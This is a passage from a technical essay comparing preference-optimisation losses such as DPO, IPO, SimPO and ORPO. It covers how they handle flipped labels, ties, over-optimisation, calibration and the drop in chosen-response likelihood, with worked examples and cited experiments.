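$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1 - \varepsilon) \log \sigma(\beta h) - \varepsilon \log \sigma(-\beta h)$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the opposite label instead and rescale:

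$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1 - \varepsilon) \log \sigma(\beta h) + \varepsilon \log \sigma(-\beta h)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ equals the true flip rate, the average of this robust DPO (rDPO) loss over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The gradient weight is $\sigma(-\beta h) - \varepsilon$ for cDPO and $\sigma(-\beta h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$ for rDPO. The table gives the weights for the running pair with $\beta$ = 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.2.

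| | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct ($h$ = 4) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| Label flipped ($h$ = −4) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Average push towards the better response, 20% flipped | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

rDPO pushes harder than DPO even when the label is wrong, but its average push equals DPO's on clean labels. cDPO weakens every push, so the average is smaller still than DPO's.

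The next table shows the preference probability that each loss implies at its optimum in the 90% example, first when similar pairs share a margin and then when the model fits a single vote. The SimPO entries use $\beta$ = 2 and $\gamma$ = 1. For IPO, the table shows margins at $\tau$ = 0.1 instead.

| Objective | Shared margin, 74% recorded agreement | Single memorised vote |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% ($h$ = 10.5) | 100% (infinite) |
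| cDPO | 64% ($h$ = 5.9) | 80% ($h$ = 13.9) |
| rDPO | 90% ($h$ = 22.0) | 100% (infinite) |
| SimPO | 85% | 100% |
| ORPO, preference term only | 74% | 100% |
| IPO | $h$ = 2.4 | $h$ = 5 |

rDPO recovers the true 90% only when the model doesn't memorise. On a single vote its weight never falls below 1/3, so the loss decreases without limit as the margin grows. The same happens with a shared margin if recorded agreement exceeds $1 - \varepsilon$, which makes it risky to overestimate the flip rate. SimPO comes close to 90% by accident, because its offset inflates agreement while the flips reduce it.

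DPO with label smoothing (cDPO) has a finite target margin, $h = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. When $\varepsilon$ is about 0.38, this target matches IPO's. Far from the target, the two losses still differ, because cDPO's gradient weight stays between $-\varepsilon$ and $1 - \varepsilon$ while IPO's keeps growing.

### Training on flipped labels

IPO's bounded target gave no clear protection against noisy labels in the only experiment here that includes IPO. Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.90 for the hinge loss SLiC, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO trained on clean labels also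 reached 0.99.

The ranking depends on when training stops. At 400 steps, DPO had fallen to 0.72 while IPO was at 0.83, and IPO stayed between 0.82 and 0.85 throughout. IPO's problem may have been too small a margin rather than overconfidence. At $\tau$ = 0.1, flipping 40% of the votes on a unanimous preference reduces IPO's best shared margin from 5 to 1.

The same paper also tested the methods on Anthropic's dialogue data without adding noise. With Llama 2 7B, rDPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%. But the comparison favours rDPO, because $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 was chosen as the best of four values for rDPO and was then used for cDPO too.

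*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) varied the flip rate while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs, with three random seeds. The table gives win rates, as judged by a reward model, against DPO trained on clean labels. Both cDPO and rDPO received the true flip rate.

| Flipped labels | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
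|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

cDPO did worse than uncorrected DPO at every flip rate, as it had on the film reviews. Its weaker average push is a possible reason, although adaptive optimisers offset some of that.

The last two columns cover methods that correct individual pairs. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO gives each pair a reliability weight $w$ and models the probability of the recorded label as $w p + (1 - w)(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the policy's implied probability for that label. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 when the policy's preference matches the label. If the policy strongly favours the other response, $w$ falls, and below one half, training on the pair favours the rejected response over the chosen one.

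These methods probably do not work by finding the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flips, along with 11% to 13% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would, yet it performed just as well. Both also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. Some of the gain probably comes from general regularisation, or from errors already in UltraFeedback.

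Detecting flipped votes one at a time also has a limit, because a flipped vote looks the same as a sincere minority vote. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and genuine votes are equally common, even the best possible detector errs with probability $1/(1 + e^{|d|})$, where $d$ is the true log-odds of the preference. When 80% of judges agree, the error rate is 20%.

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why uncorrected DPO is vulnerable to mislabelled pairs. A policy that has learned the true preference disagrees with the wrong label, so DPO gives that pair a high weight. Their main remedy multiplies each response's implied reward by a factor that grows with that response's uncertainty, and it improved on DPO with GPT-2 Medium. The remedy initially strengthens the gradient on uncertain pairs, although they describe it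 as having a weakening effect. If both responses have a factor of 2, the pair's gradient starts at twice DPO's and falls below DPO's only when $\beta h$ exceeds 0.88.

### Noise that follows a pattern

Real labelling errors are rarely random. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, flipped labels according to features such as response length and the model's uncertainty. The table gives win rates against the SFT model after training on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o as judge.

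| Model | Flipped labels | DPO | SimPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 62.9% | 62.8% | 64.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 56.1% | 39.0% | 56.1% | 55.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 45.8% | 54.8% | 47.8% | 44.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 35.4% | 45.0% | 34.6% | 36.7% |

rDPO lost its advantage here, probably because its correction assumes that every pair is equally likely to be flipped. SimPO was far worse than DPO on Llama at 40% and about nine points better on Mistral at both rates, so neither is consistently more robust.

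Ranking accuracy can hide the damage from noisy labels. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, flipping 10% of the labels in a cleaner version of Anthropic's dialogue data reduced DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs from 98.9% to 93.5%, but reduced its win rate from 87% to 34%. SimPO's win rate fell from 65% to 30%.

Xu, Ye and colleagues also trained a small model to predict which labels had been flipped and used its estimates in the loss. This flipping-aware DPO reached 68.5% on Llama and 59.0% on Mistral with 40% of labels flipped. The test favours the method because a model of the same form generated the flips, although the predictor was given only length features.

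Sun and colleagues tested SimPO on Mistral-Instruct with some preference labels randomly flipped, comparing the original loss with three modified versions, one of which uses rDPO's correction. The original ranked last in both noisy settings they report.

None of these experiments includes ORPO. Its SFT term raises the likelihood of whichever response the label marks as chosen, at full strength even when the preference term has become small. Flipped labels should therefore harm ORPO in a way that correcting the preference term alone can't fix. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO, IPO and SLiC after a finite number of training steps. They find that the effect of noise depends on the noise rate, the distribution of the preference data and the number of samples.

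### Near-ties

A correct label can still overstate a preference if the two responses are almost equally good. Many developers discard such pairs. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping them in the training data, using two translation tasks and summaries of Reddit posts. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them automatically. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference and the two closest in score as a tie, marking the slightly better one as chosen.

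Adding tied pairs reduced DPO's task performance at nearly every KL divergence from the reference. It also kept the policy closer to the reference. Chen and colleagues point out that the ideal margin for a 50% preference is zero, so training on a tie pushes the policy to keep the reference's ratio between the two responses. The effect was strongest in translation, where half the pairs were ties.

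Their alternative is to label ties explicitly and replace the Bradley-Terry model with one that allows for them. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 version, the probability of a win is $\sigma(\beta h - \alpha)$, and the probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting both responses' win probabilities from 1. With $\alpha = \log 3$, equally good responses tie half the time. On the running pair, the weight is +0.67 if the label is a win, compared with +0.40 under DPO. If the label is a tie, the weight is −0.15, which pulls the margin back towards zero. With this loss and a similar one based on Davidson's model, adding ties no longer reduced performance, and the policy still stayed closer to the reference.

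The win term has the same form as SimPO's loss, with $\alpha$ in place of $\gamma$. SimPO's offset could therefore be interpreted as leaving some probability for ties. With $\gamma$ = 1 and equal scores, each response would have a 27% chance of winning, and the remaining 46% would be the chance of a tie. But SimPO's data contain no ties that would shrink a margin, so the offset only strengthens the push to widen it. Chen and colleagues tested tied pairs with DPO and its two variants, but not with IPO, ORPO or SimPO.

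### Rating gaps

Many datasets score each response, and the difference $\Delta$ between the two scores shows how much better the chosen one is. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses $\Delta$ in three ways. For simplicity, the formulas below give the ratings and the votes equal weight.

| Method | Loss | Best margin, $\Delta$ = 0.5 | Best margin, $\Delta$ = 3 |
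|---|---|---|---|
| Rating DPO | $-\log \sigma(\beta h - \Delta)$ | infinite | infinite |
| Rating IPO | $(\beta h - \Delta - \frac{1}{2})^2$ | 10 | 35 |
| Maximum-likelihood version | $-\log \sigma(\beta h) + \frac{1}{2}(\beta h - \Delta)^2$ | 8.1 | 30.5 |

The margins are for a single vote with $\beta$ = 0.1. Rating DPO pushes harder on pairs with a large gap, but still has no finite target. On the running pair, its weight is 0.52 for the small gap and 0.93 for the large one. Rating IPO gives each pair its own target, which addresses the objection that IPO treats easy and hard pairs alike. The maximum-likelihood version adds a squared term to DPO, which keeps every margin finite.

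Ratings help most when nearly all votes favour the same response, because the vote split then barely changes as the reward gap grows. DPO's error bound includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Viano and colleagues prove that their DPO-based methods avoid this factor, even when the ratings are somewhat inaccurate.

In experiments on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rating DPO had the highest average win rate and the maximum-likelihood version came second, ahead of DPO, IPO and SimPO. Rating IPO did less well, so a finite target doesn't explain why rating DPO did best. The new methods also use information that the older ones don't.

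*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) asks annotators which of two preferences is stronger, a simpler judgement than a score. These labels can also be wrong. When 10% or 30% of them were randomly flipped, the learned model became worse at separating strong preferences from weak ones.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps improving the quantity it optimises while the model's text gets worse. In RLHF, the usual explanation is that the policy exploits errors in the reward model. DPO and IPO have no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in both.

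They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. For each size they compared DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$, training for one epoch and saving intermediate checkpoints. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset.

For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence from the reference model and then fell. In runs with weak regularisation, quality usually peaked within the first 25% of the epoch, while the KL divergence kept growing. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 steps, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 150 of them. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. Stopping after one epoch therefore does not reliably prevent over-optimisation.

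An equation from earlier work on RLHF fits the curves. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ as fitted constants,

$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b \log d)$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. A quadratic curve in $d$ fits about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall more than this particular law.

IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than DPO and SLiC, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. It also ended at lower KL divergences for the same $\beta$, but this is weaker evidence because DPO needs a larger $\beta$ than IPO for the same regularisation early in training. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points. These results still favour a bounded target, unlike the test with 40% flipped labels.

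Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues repeated the experiment for only DPO and SLiC, using Gemma 2 2B and Anthropic's dialogue data, and saw the same rise and fall. The evidence for IPO's advantage therefore comes from one model family and one task. They didn't test SimPO or ORPO, but Meng and colleagues' results suggest that SimPO has a similar problem, since its win rate rose and then fell as $\gamma$ increased.

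Adding R-DPO's length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse. Choosing the checkpoint with the best ranking accuracy would not help either, because accuracy had no clear relationship with win rate among models of the same size.

The proposed cause is that the preference pairs contain almost no information about other responses. To isolate this effect, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a tree of short action sequences, with three demonstrations and one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the preference pair.

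### Narrowed outputs

In theory, the losses differ in how far they concentrate the policy on one answer. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, each one token long, and 80% of judges prefer the first. The table gives the first answer's probability at each loss's optimum, for two different reference models. SimPO and ORPO don't use the reference model, so their results are the same in both columns.

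| Objective | Reference gives it 50% | Reference gives it 80% |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.99998% |
| DPO, $\beta$ = 1 | 80% | 94% |
| IPO, $\tau$ = 0.1 | 95% | 99% |
| SimPO, $\beta$ = 2, $\gamma$ = 1 | 75% | 75% |
| ORPO, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 78% | 78% |

At its usual $\beta$, DPO almost eliminates an answer that a fifth of judges prefer. It does this even when it fits the data exactly, with an implied probability of 80% that the other answer is preferred. The near-elimination follows from the RLHF objective, which rewards the policy for producing the better answer and only weakly penalises it for moving away from the reference.

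SimPO's result is mild only for very short answers. Its margin is a per-token average, so for two 20-token answers the same settings make the preferred one about two billion times more likely than the other. If the model memorises single votes on the one-token answers, DPO, SimPO and ORPO all push the chosen answer's probability towards 100%, while IPO stops at 99.3% if the two answers start out equally likely.

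In the best-known measurement of output diversity under ORPO, Hong and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and measured how similar the answers were. On Phi-2, the average similarity was 0.89 for ORPO and 0.80 for DPO, so ORPO's answers to a given prompt varied less. But its answers to different prompts were less alike than DPO's, which suggests that they were more specific to the prompt.

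The mismatch may arise partly because the prediction assumes many votes per prompt. With a single chosen response, ORPO's SFT term raises that response's probability. The weak DPO baseline on Phi-2 may also have widened the gap, since a model that writes poor answers can easily write varied ones.

That comparison leaves out IPO and SimPO. In the tree experiment, training with IPO left probability concentrated on a few sequences outside the data, which hints that IPO may narrow outputs. But the experiment used one preference pair and a tiny network, so it is weak evidence about the variety of a language model's answers. SimPO's fairly small KL divergence from its starting model doesn't rule out narrowing, because a policy can lose variety without moving far by that measure.

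### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives 80% probability are right 80% of the time. The table of one-token answers also covers the case where the first answer is correct for 80% of similar questions and each pair marks the correct answer as chosen. A calibrated reference model then gives the first answer 80% probability, as in the right-hand column. In this case, DPO and IPO make the model overconfident, while SimPO and ORPO leave it slightly underconfident.

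Chen and colleagues write the optimal DPO policy's odds as the reference's odds multiplied by the true odds to the power $1/\beta$. If the reference is calibrated, the policy's odds are therefore the true odds to the power $1 + 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, true odds of 4 to 1 become policy odds of about 4 million to 1. No finite $\beta$ preserves calibration, except on questions where both answers are equally likely to be right.

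None of the four losses refers to the confidence a model expresses in words, so that confidence changes only through the responses in the pairs. If judges prefer answers that sound certain, all four objectives will make the model sound more certain, whether or not it is right more often.

OpenAI reported in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that the model was less well calibrated after preference training. On a subset of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. But OpenAI used RLHF, so the result doesn't show how the four offline objectives compare.

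The noise and over-optimisation experiments above don't fill that gap, because they measure rewards, win rates, ranking accuracy and KL divergence, none of which shows whether a model's confidence in its answers matches their accuracy. The ordering in the table, with DPO the most overconfident and SimPO and ORPO the least, is therefore a prediction about very short answers that these experiments don't test for any of the four objectives.

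## When the margin grows and the chosen response becomes less likely

The margin depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can grow while both responses become less likely. In the running example, the policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −36. Suppose training lowers them to −25 and −50. The raw margin rises from 16 to 25, the reference-relative margin rises from 4 to 13, and DPO's loss at $\beta$ = 0.1 falls from 0.513 to 0.241. Yet the policy is now $e^5$, or about 150, times less likely to write the chosen response.

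*Unintentional Unalignment* introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses as the training loss falls. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

### Where the probability goes

A policy's probabilities sum to one, so other responses must gain whatever probability the pair loses. For the running pair this amount is tiny, since the chosen response started at about 2 in a billion. The loss can still matter because the parameter changes that cause it also affect every other response, including those the model is likely to write.

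Single-token responses make it easy to see where the chosen response's lost probability goes. *Unintentional Unalignment* used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Each model went through SFT on the preferred tokens and then DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

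| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | "Yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | "Yes", "yeah", other spellings of "no" |

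The probability of the chosen response fell most in Llama, but this did no damage because its answer still expressed agreement with the statement and differed only in capitalization or a leading space. The fall was smaller in OLMo, but the model moved towards the opposite answer. The size of the fall is therefore a poor guide to the harm. These runs also rule out several explanations that depend on long responses or conflicting training examples, since each run had one prompt and one token per response. IPO gave similar results.

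### How the two responses become coupled

Single-token displacement can happen only because a model's logits, the scores it converts into token probabilities, don't move independently. If they did, DPO would raise the chosen token's logit, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave the rest alone, so the chosen token would always become more likely.

But the logits share parameters. The network computes a hidden vector from the text so far, and each token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the token's own vector. When training changes the hidden vector, every logit changes. Here is an invented example where each vector has one dimension, running from disagreement to agreement.

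| Token | Token's vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1.0 | 10.0% | 46.6% |
| No (chosen) | −1.0 | 60.0% | 37.9% |
| Never (rejected) | −1.2 | 30.0% | 15.5% |

The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is +0.2, so training widens the margin by moving the hidden vector upwards, which is also the direction of "Yes". After the hidden vector has moved by 1, "No" is 2.4 times as likely as "Never", up from 2 times, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

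Real models have thousands of dimensions, and training also changes the token vectors. *Unintentional Unalignment* proves a more general result for that case, treating the hidden vectors as free parameters. The probability of the chosen token falls faster when the token's vector points in a similar direction to the rejected token's, and when the vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one.

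For responses of any length, the coupling appears in the gradients. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, and $d_w$ and $d_l$ for how hard the loss pushes on each. A small training step of size $\eta$ then changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(d_w \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - d_l\, g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

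$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(d_w\, g_w \cdot g_l - d_l \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big)$$

If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, their dot product measures how much a small gradient step on one response changes the log-probability of the other. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this effect gradient entanglement. DPO gives the two gradients equal weight and opposite signs, so a small step makes the chosen response less likely whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$.

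Suppose that $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ is 100, $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ is 400 because the rejected response is longer, and the dot product is 150. With $d_w = d_l = 1$, the log-probability of the chosen response changes by 100 − 150 = −50 times the step size, and that of the rejected response by 150 − 400 = −250 times the step size. Both responses become less likely, while the margin grows by 200 times the step size.

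A different ratio $d_w/d_l$ would fix this. The chosen response becomes more likely if the ratio is above 150/100 = 1.5, and the rejected one becomes less likely if it is below 400/150 ≈ 2.67. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) derives conditions of this kind for a range of objectives. Some ratio satisfies both conditions whenever the two gradients are not parallel, but the ratios that work vary between pairs and during training.

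### Why "2 + 2 = 5" can drag down "2 + 2 = 4"

The standard example of coupling is a pair of near-identical responses, such as a chosen "2 + 2 = 4" and a rejected "2 + 2 = 5", each followed by the same ten tokens.

The tokens before the answer are identical in both responses and have the same context, so their contributions to the margin cancel. At the answer token, training raises the probability of "4" and lowers that of "5", as intended. But if the model already gives "4" a probability of 90%, this token can add at most 0.105 to the chosen response's log-probability.

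The problem comes from the shared tokens after the answer. The model probably gives them higher probability after the correct answer than after the wrong one. Suppose each has a probability of 95% after "4" and 80% after "5". Because the two contexts are almost the same, a parameter change that lowers a token's logit in one will lower it by about as much in the other. Lowering the logit by 1 in both contexts reduces the token's probability from 95% to 87% after "4" and from 80% to 60% after "5". Over ten tokens, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 0.8 and that of the rejected one by 3.0, so the margin grows by about 2.1. Making the shared text less likely in both contexts can therefore reduce the DPO loss far more than changing the probabilities of the answer tokens can.

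*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* analyses this effect of a shared suffix in a simplified model. The example also shows why it matters most for subjects such as mathematics, where one token can separate a right answer from a wrong one and most of the surrounding text is worth keeping.

But surface similarity doesn't predict displacement well in ordinary chat data. *Unintentional Unalignment* ranked UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other. Training on subsets from nearly the whole range of this ranking raised the chosen responses' average log-probability, and the few falls were small. Most chat pairs probably differ too much in wording for the shared-suffix effect to dominate.

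### The squeezing effect

Lowering the probability of a response that is already unlikely can also make the model's most likely response more likely and all the others less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) examines this squeezing effect, which results from how a model turns logits into probabilities.

A gradient step that makes a token less likely lowers that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its probability. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 60%, the chosen token 20%, another token 19% and the rejected token 1%. A step of size 1 that acts only on the rejected token adds 0.6 to the most likely token's logit and 0.2 to the chosen token's. After rescaling, the most likely token has 70% and the chosen token has 16%. The rejected token had at most 1% to lose, so most of the increase came from the chosen token and the other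 token.

The same step makes the chosen token more likely when the rejected token also starts out likely. For example, if the rejected token starts at 40%, the favourite at 35%, the chosen token at 20% and another token at 5%, the step raises the chosen token to 24%.

When the chosen and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, DPO's upward push on the chosen token cancels the spreading effect of its downward push on the rejected token. After the responses diverge, nothing in the chosen response directly balances the downward push on the rejected tokens. The squeezing can then affect other contexts, because they share the same parameters.

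DPO keeps making rejected responses less likely, so the drop in the chosen response's likelihood should grow as training continues. Published training curves fit this prediction. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected one's fell throughout. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model that handles images and text, with the chosen response's implicit reward dropping markedly after step 1,000. A short run may therefore end before the drop becomes visible.

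*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured how DPO training on Anthropic's dialogue data shifted probability in Pythia-410M, a small model. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected responses by 26.35, so the margin grew by 14.45. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85, making that output about 350 times more likely, although the preference pairs contain no information about its quality.

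### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a safety experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The experiment aimed to make two instruction-tuned models, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. For each unsafe prompt from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, the model wrote two answers, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked between them.

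DPO on these pairs had the opposite effect. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. A trade-off against helpfulness can't explain the result, because the models were trained only to refuse.

Both models were already fairly safe, so for over 70% of the prompts, both the chosen and rejected responses were refusals. On these pairs, DPO made one refusal less likely to favour a similar one, as with "Never" and "No". Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, made the chosen responses less likely and lowered refusal rates.

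To find the harmful pairs in advance, *Unintentional Unalignment* proposes the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Write $H_w$ for the sum of the hidden vectors that the model computes along the chosen response, and $H_l$ for the same sum along the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The score has the same form as the condition under which DPO makes the chosen response less likely, but it uses hidden vectors in place of gradients. Computing it takes one forward pass over the dataset, whereas comparing gradients would need a backward pass for each response.

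The test of the CHES score ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs, taken from five points in the CHES ranking. The chosen responses' log-probability fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. In every model tested on UltraFeedback, ordering the groups by score exactly matched ordering them by this change. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Hidden vectors from different responses nearly always have a positive dot product, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score.

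### What holds the chosen response up in each objective

The table gives each objective's loss on the running pair before training and after two possible changes. In both changes, the chosen response's log-probability falls from −20 to −25. The settings are $\beta$ = 0.1 for DPO, $\tau$ = 0.1 for IPO, $\beta$ = 2 and $\gamma$ = 1 for SimPO, and $\lambda$ = 0.1 for ORPO.

| Objective | Start: −20 and −36 | −25 and −50 | −25 and −42 |
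|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| IPO | 1 | 64 | 0 |
| SimPO | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.62 |
| ORPO | 1.08 | 1.32 | 1.33 |

DPO's loss falls in both cases. Its reference model doesn't help, because it only shifts the margin by a constant.

IPO penalises the change to −25 and −50 heavily, but only because the margin has overshot its target of 5. At −25 and −42, the margin is on target, so the loss is zero. IPO can limit displacement indirectly, since a pair at its target no longer pushes the rejected response down, but it doesn't restore probability that the chosen response has already lost.

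SimPO has no term for the chosen response's level either, but its length normalisation changes the balance between the two pushes. On the running pair, each chosen token gets twice the push of each rejected token, so $d_w/d_l$ is 2. With the invented gradients above, this ratio lies between 1.5 and 2.67, and the chosen response becomes more likely where DPO would make it less likely. This protection depends on the rejected response being longer, because SimPO's ratio is 1, the same as DPO's, when the two responses have equal length.

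SimPO's experiments with $\gamma$ show that displacement still happens. A larger $\gamma$ lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses, and very large values could make the model degenerate.

ORPO is the only one of the four with a term that directly rewards a likely chosen response. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the weighted preference term on the running pair starts at 0.078 and can't go below zero. If the chosen response's average log-probability falls by more than 0.078, the pair's total loss must rise, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. This limits the chosen response's total log-probability to no lower than −21.6 before the loss exceeds its starting value. With $\lambda$ = 1 the limit is −35.6, which is too low to constrain training much.

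That helps explain why both responses became less likely in Mistral 7B at $\lambda$ = 1. In OPT-350M, by contrast, Hong and colleagues found that $\lambda$ = 1 kept the chosen responses about as likely as SFT alone did. The SFT term can also be too strong. For the running pair at $\lambda$ = 0.1, $d_w/d_l$ is about 24, and with the invented gradients both responses would become more likely.

### Does a falling chosen probability do harm?

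*MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. The average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the reference equals minus a KL divergence, so it can't be positive. After SFT on the chosen responses, those responses resemble typical samples from the reference, so their average log-probability should fall as soon as the policy moves away from the reference.

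"Inevitably" is too strong, because the argument concerns the average over all of the reference's responses. If the reference gives two responses 50% each and the policy gives the preferred one 80% and the other 20%, the average log-ratio is −0.22 even though the preferred response has become more likely. It does follow from the argument that a moderate fall may only mean the policy has moved some probability to responses outside the dataset. Those could be better than the chosen responses, which are only the better of two candidates and in many cases come from weaker models.

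*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested whether keeping the chosen response likely makes a model better. It tracked win rates and the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses throughout training. Neither a higher likelihood for the chosen responses nor a wider margin over the rejected ones consistently improved performance. The best checkpoint was not among those that best combined a high likelihood for chosen responses with a low likelihood for rejected ones.

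The SimPO results are consistent with this. SimPO's win rate at first rose as a larger $\gamma$ made the chosen responses less likely, and adding an SFT term hurt its chat performance. *Unintentional Unalignment* also acknowledges that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, since DPO has often improved models there.

I think these findings are compatible with the refusal experiment, because the tasks differ in how many good answers they have. An open-ended question has many, so when training makes one good answer less likely, the probability can easily move to another. A sum has only one correct result, and only refusals are acceptable responses to an unsafe request. When training lowers the probability of a refusal, or of the text around a correct result, many of the other possible responses are wrong.

 

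Harm is also more likely when the model represents the chosen and rejected responses similarly, a similarity that CHES measures, or when the model already assigns the rejected response a very low probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* argues that pushing down rejected responses is normally useful, and that the damage comes from continuing after they have become extremely improbable, when there is little left to learn from the pair.

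Conflicting preference data can also lower a chosen response's probability without any squeezing. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true win rate, among the pairs it appears in, exceeds the win rate the policy implies. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons will therefore lose probability if the policy implies 75%, but this needs no remedy because it corrects the policy's overestimate.

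### Adding an SFT term

The simplest remedy is to add the chosen response's negative log-likelihood to the DPO loss. On the running pair, DPO with $\beta$ = 0.1 multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability by a factor of 0.04. The added term, with a weight of 1 and averaged over 20 tokens, increases that factor by 0.05 for each chosen token and raises $d_w/d_l$ from 1 to about 2.2.

The balance then shifts during training, because DPO's push weakens as the margin grows and the SFT term's does not. When $\beta h$ reaches 4, the ratio is about 29, and the pair mostly trains the model to imitate the chosen response. This is useful if the chosen responses are excellent, but a drawback if the model can already do better.

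In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the fall in refusal rates. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, however, found that an SFT term had little influence on the model when it couldn't change the likelihood of the responses, and that a model can also over-optimise likelihood.

### DPO-Positive

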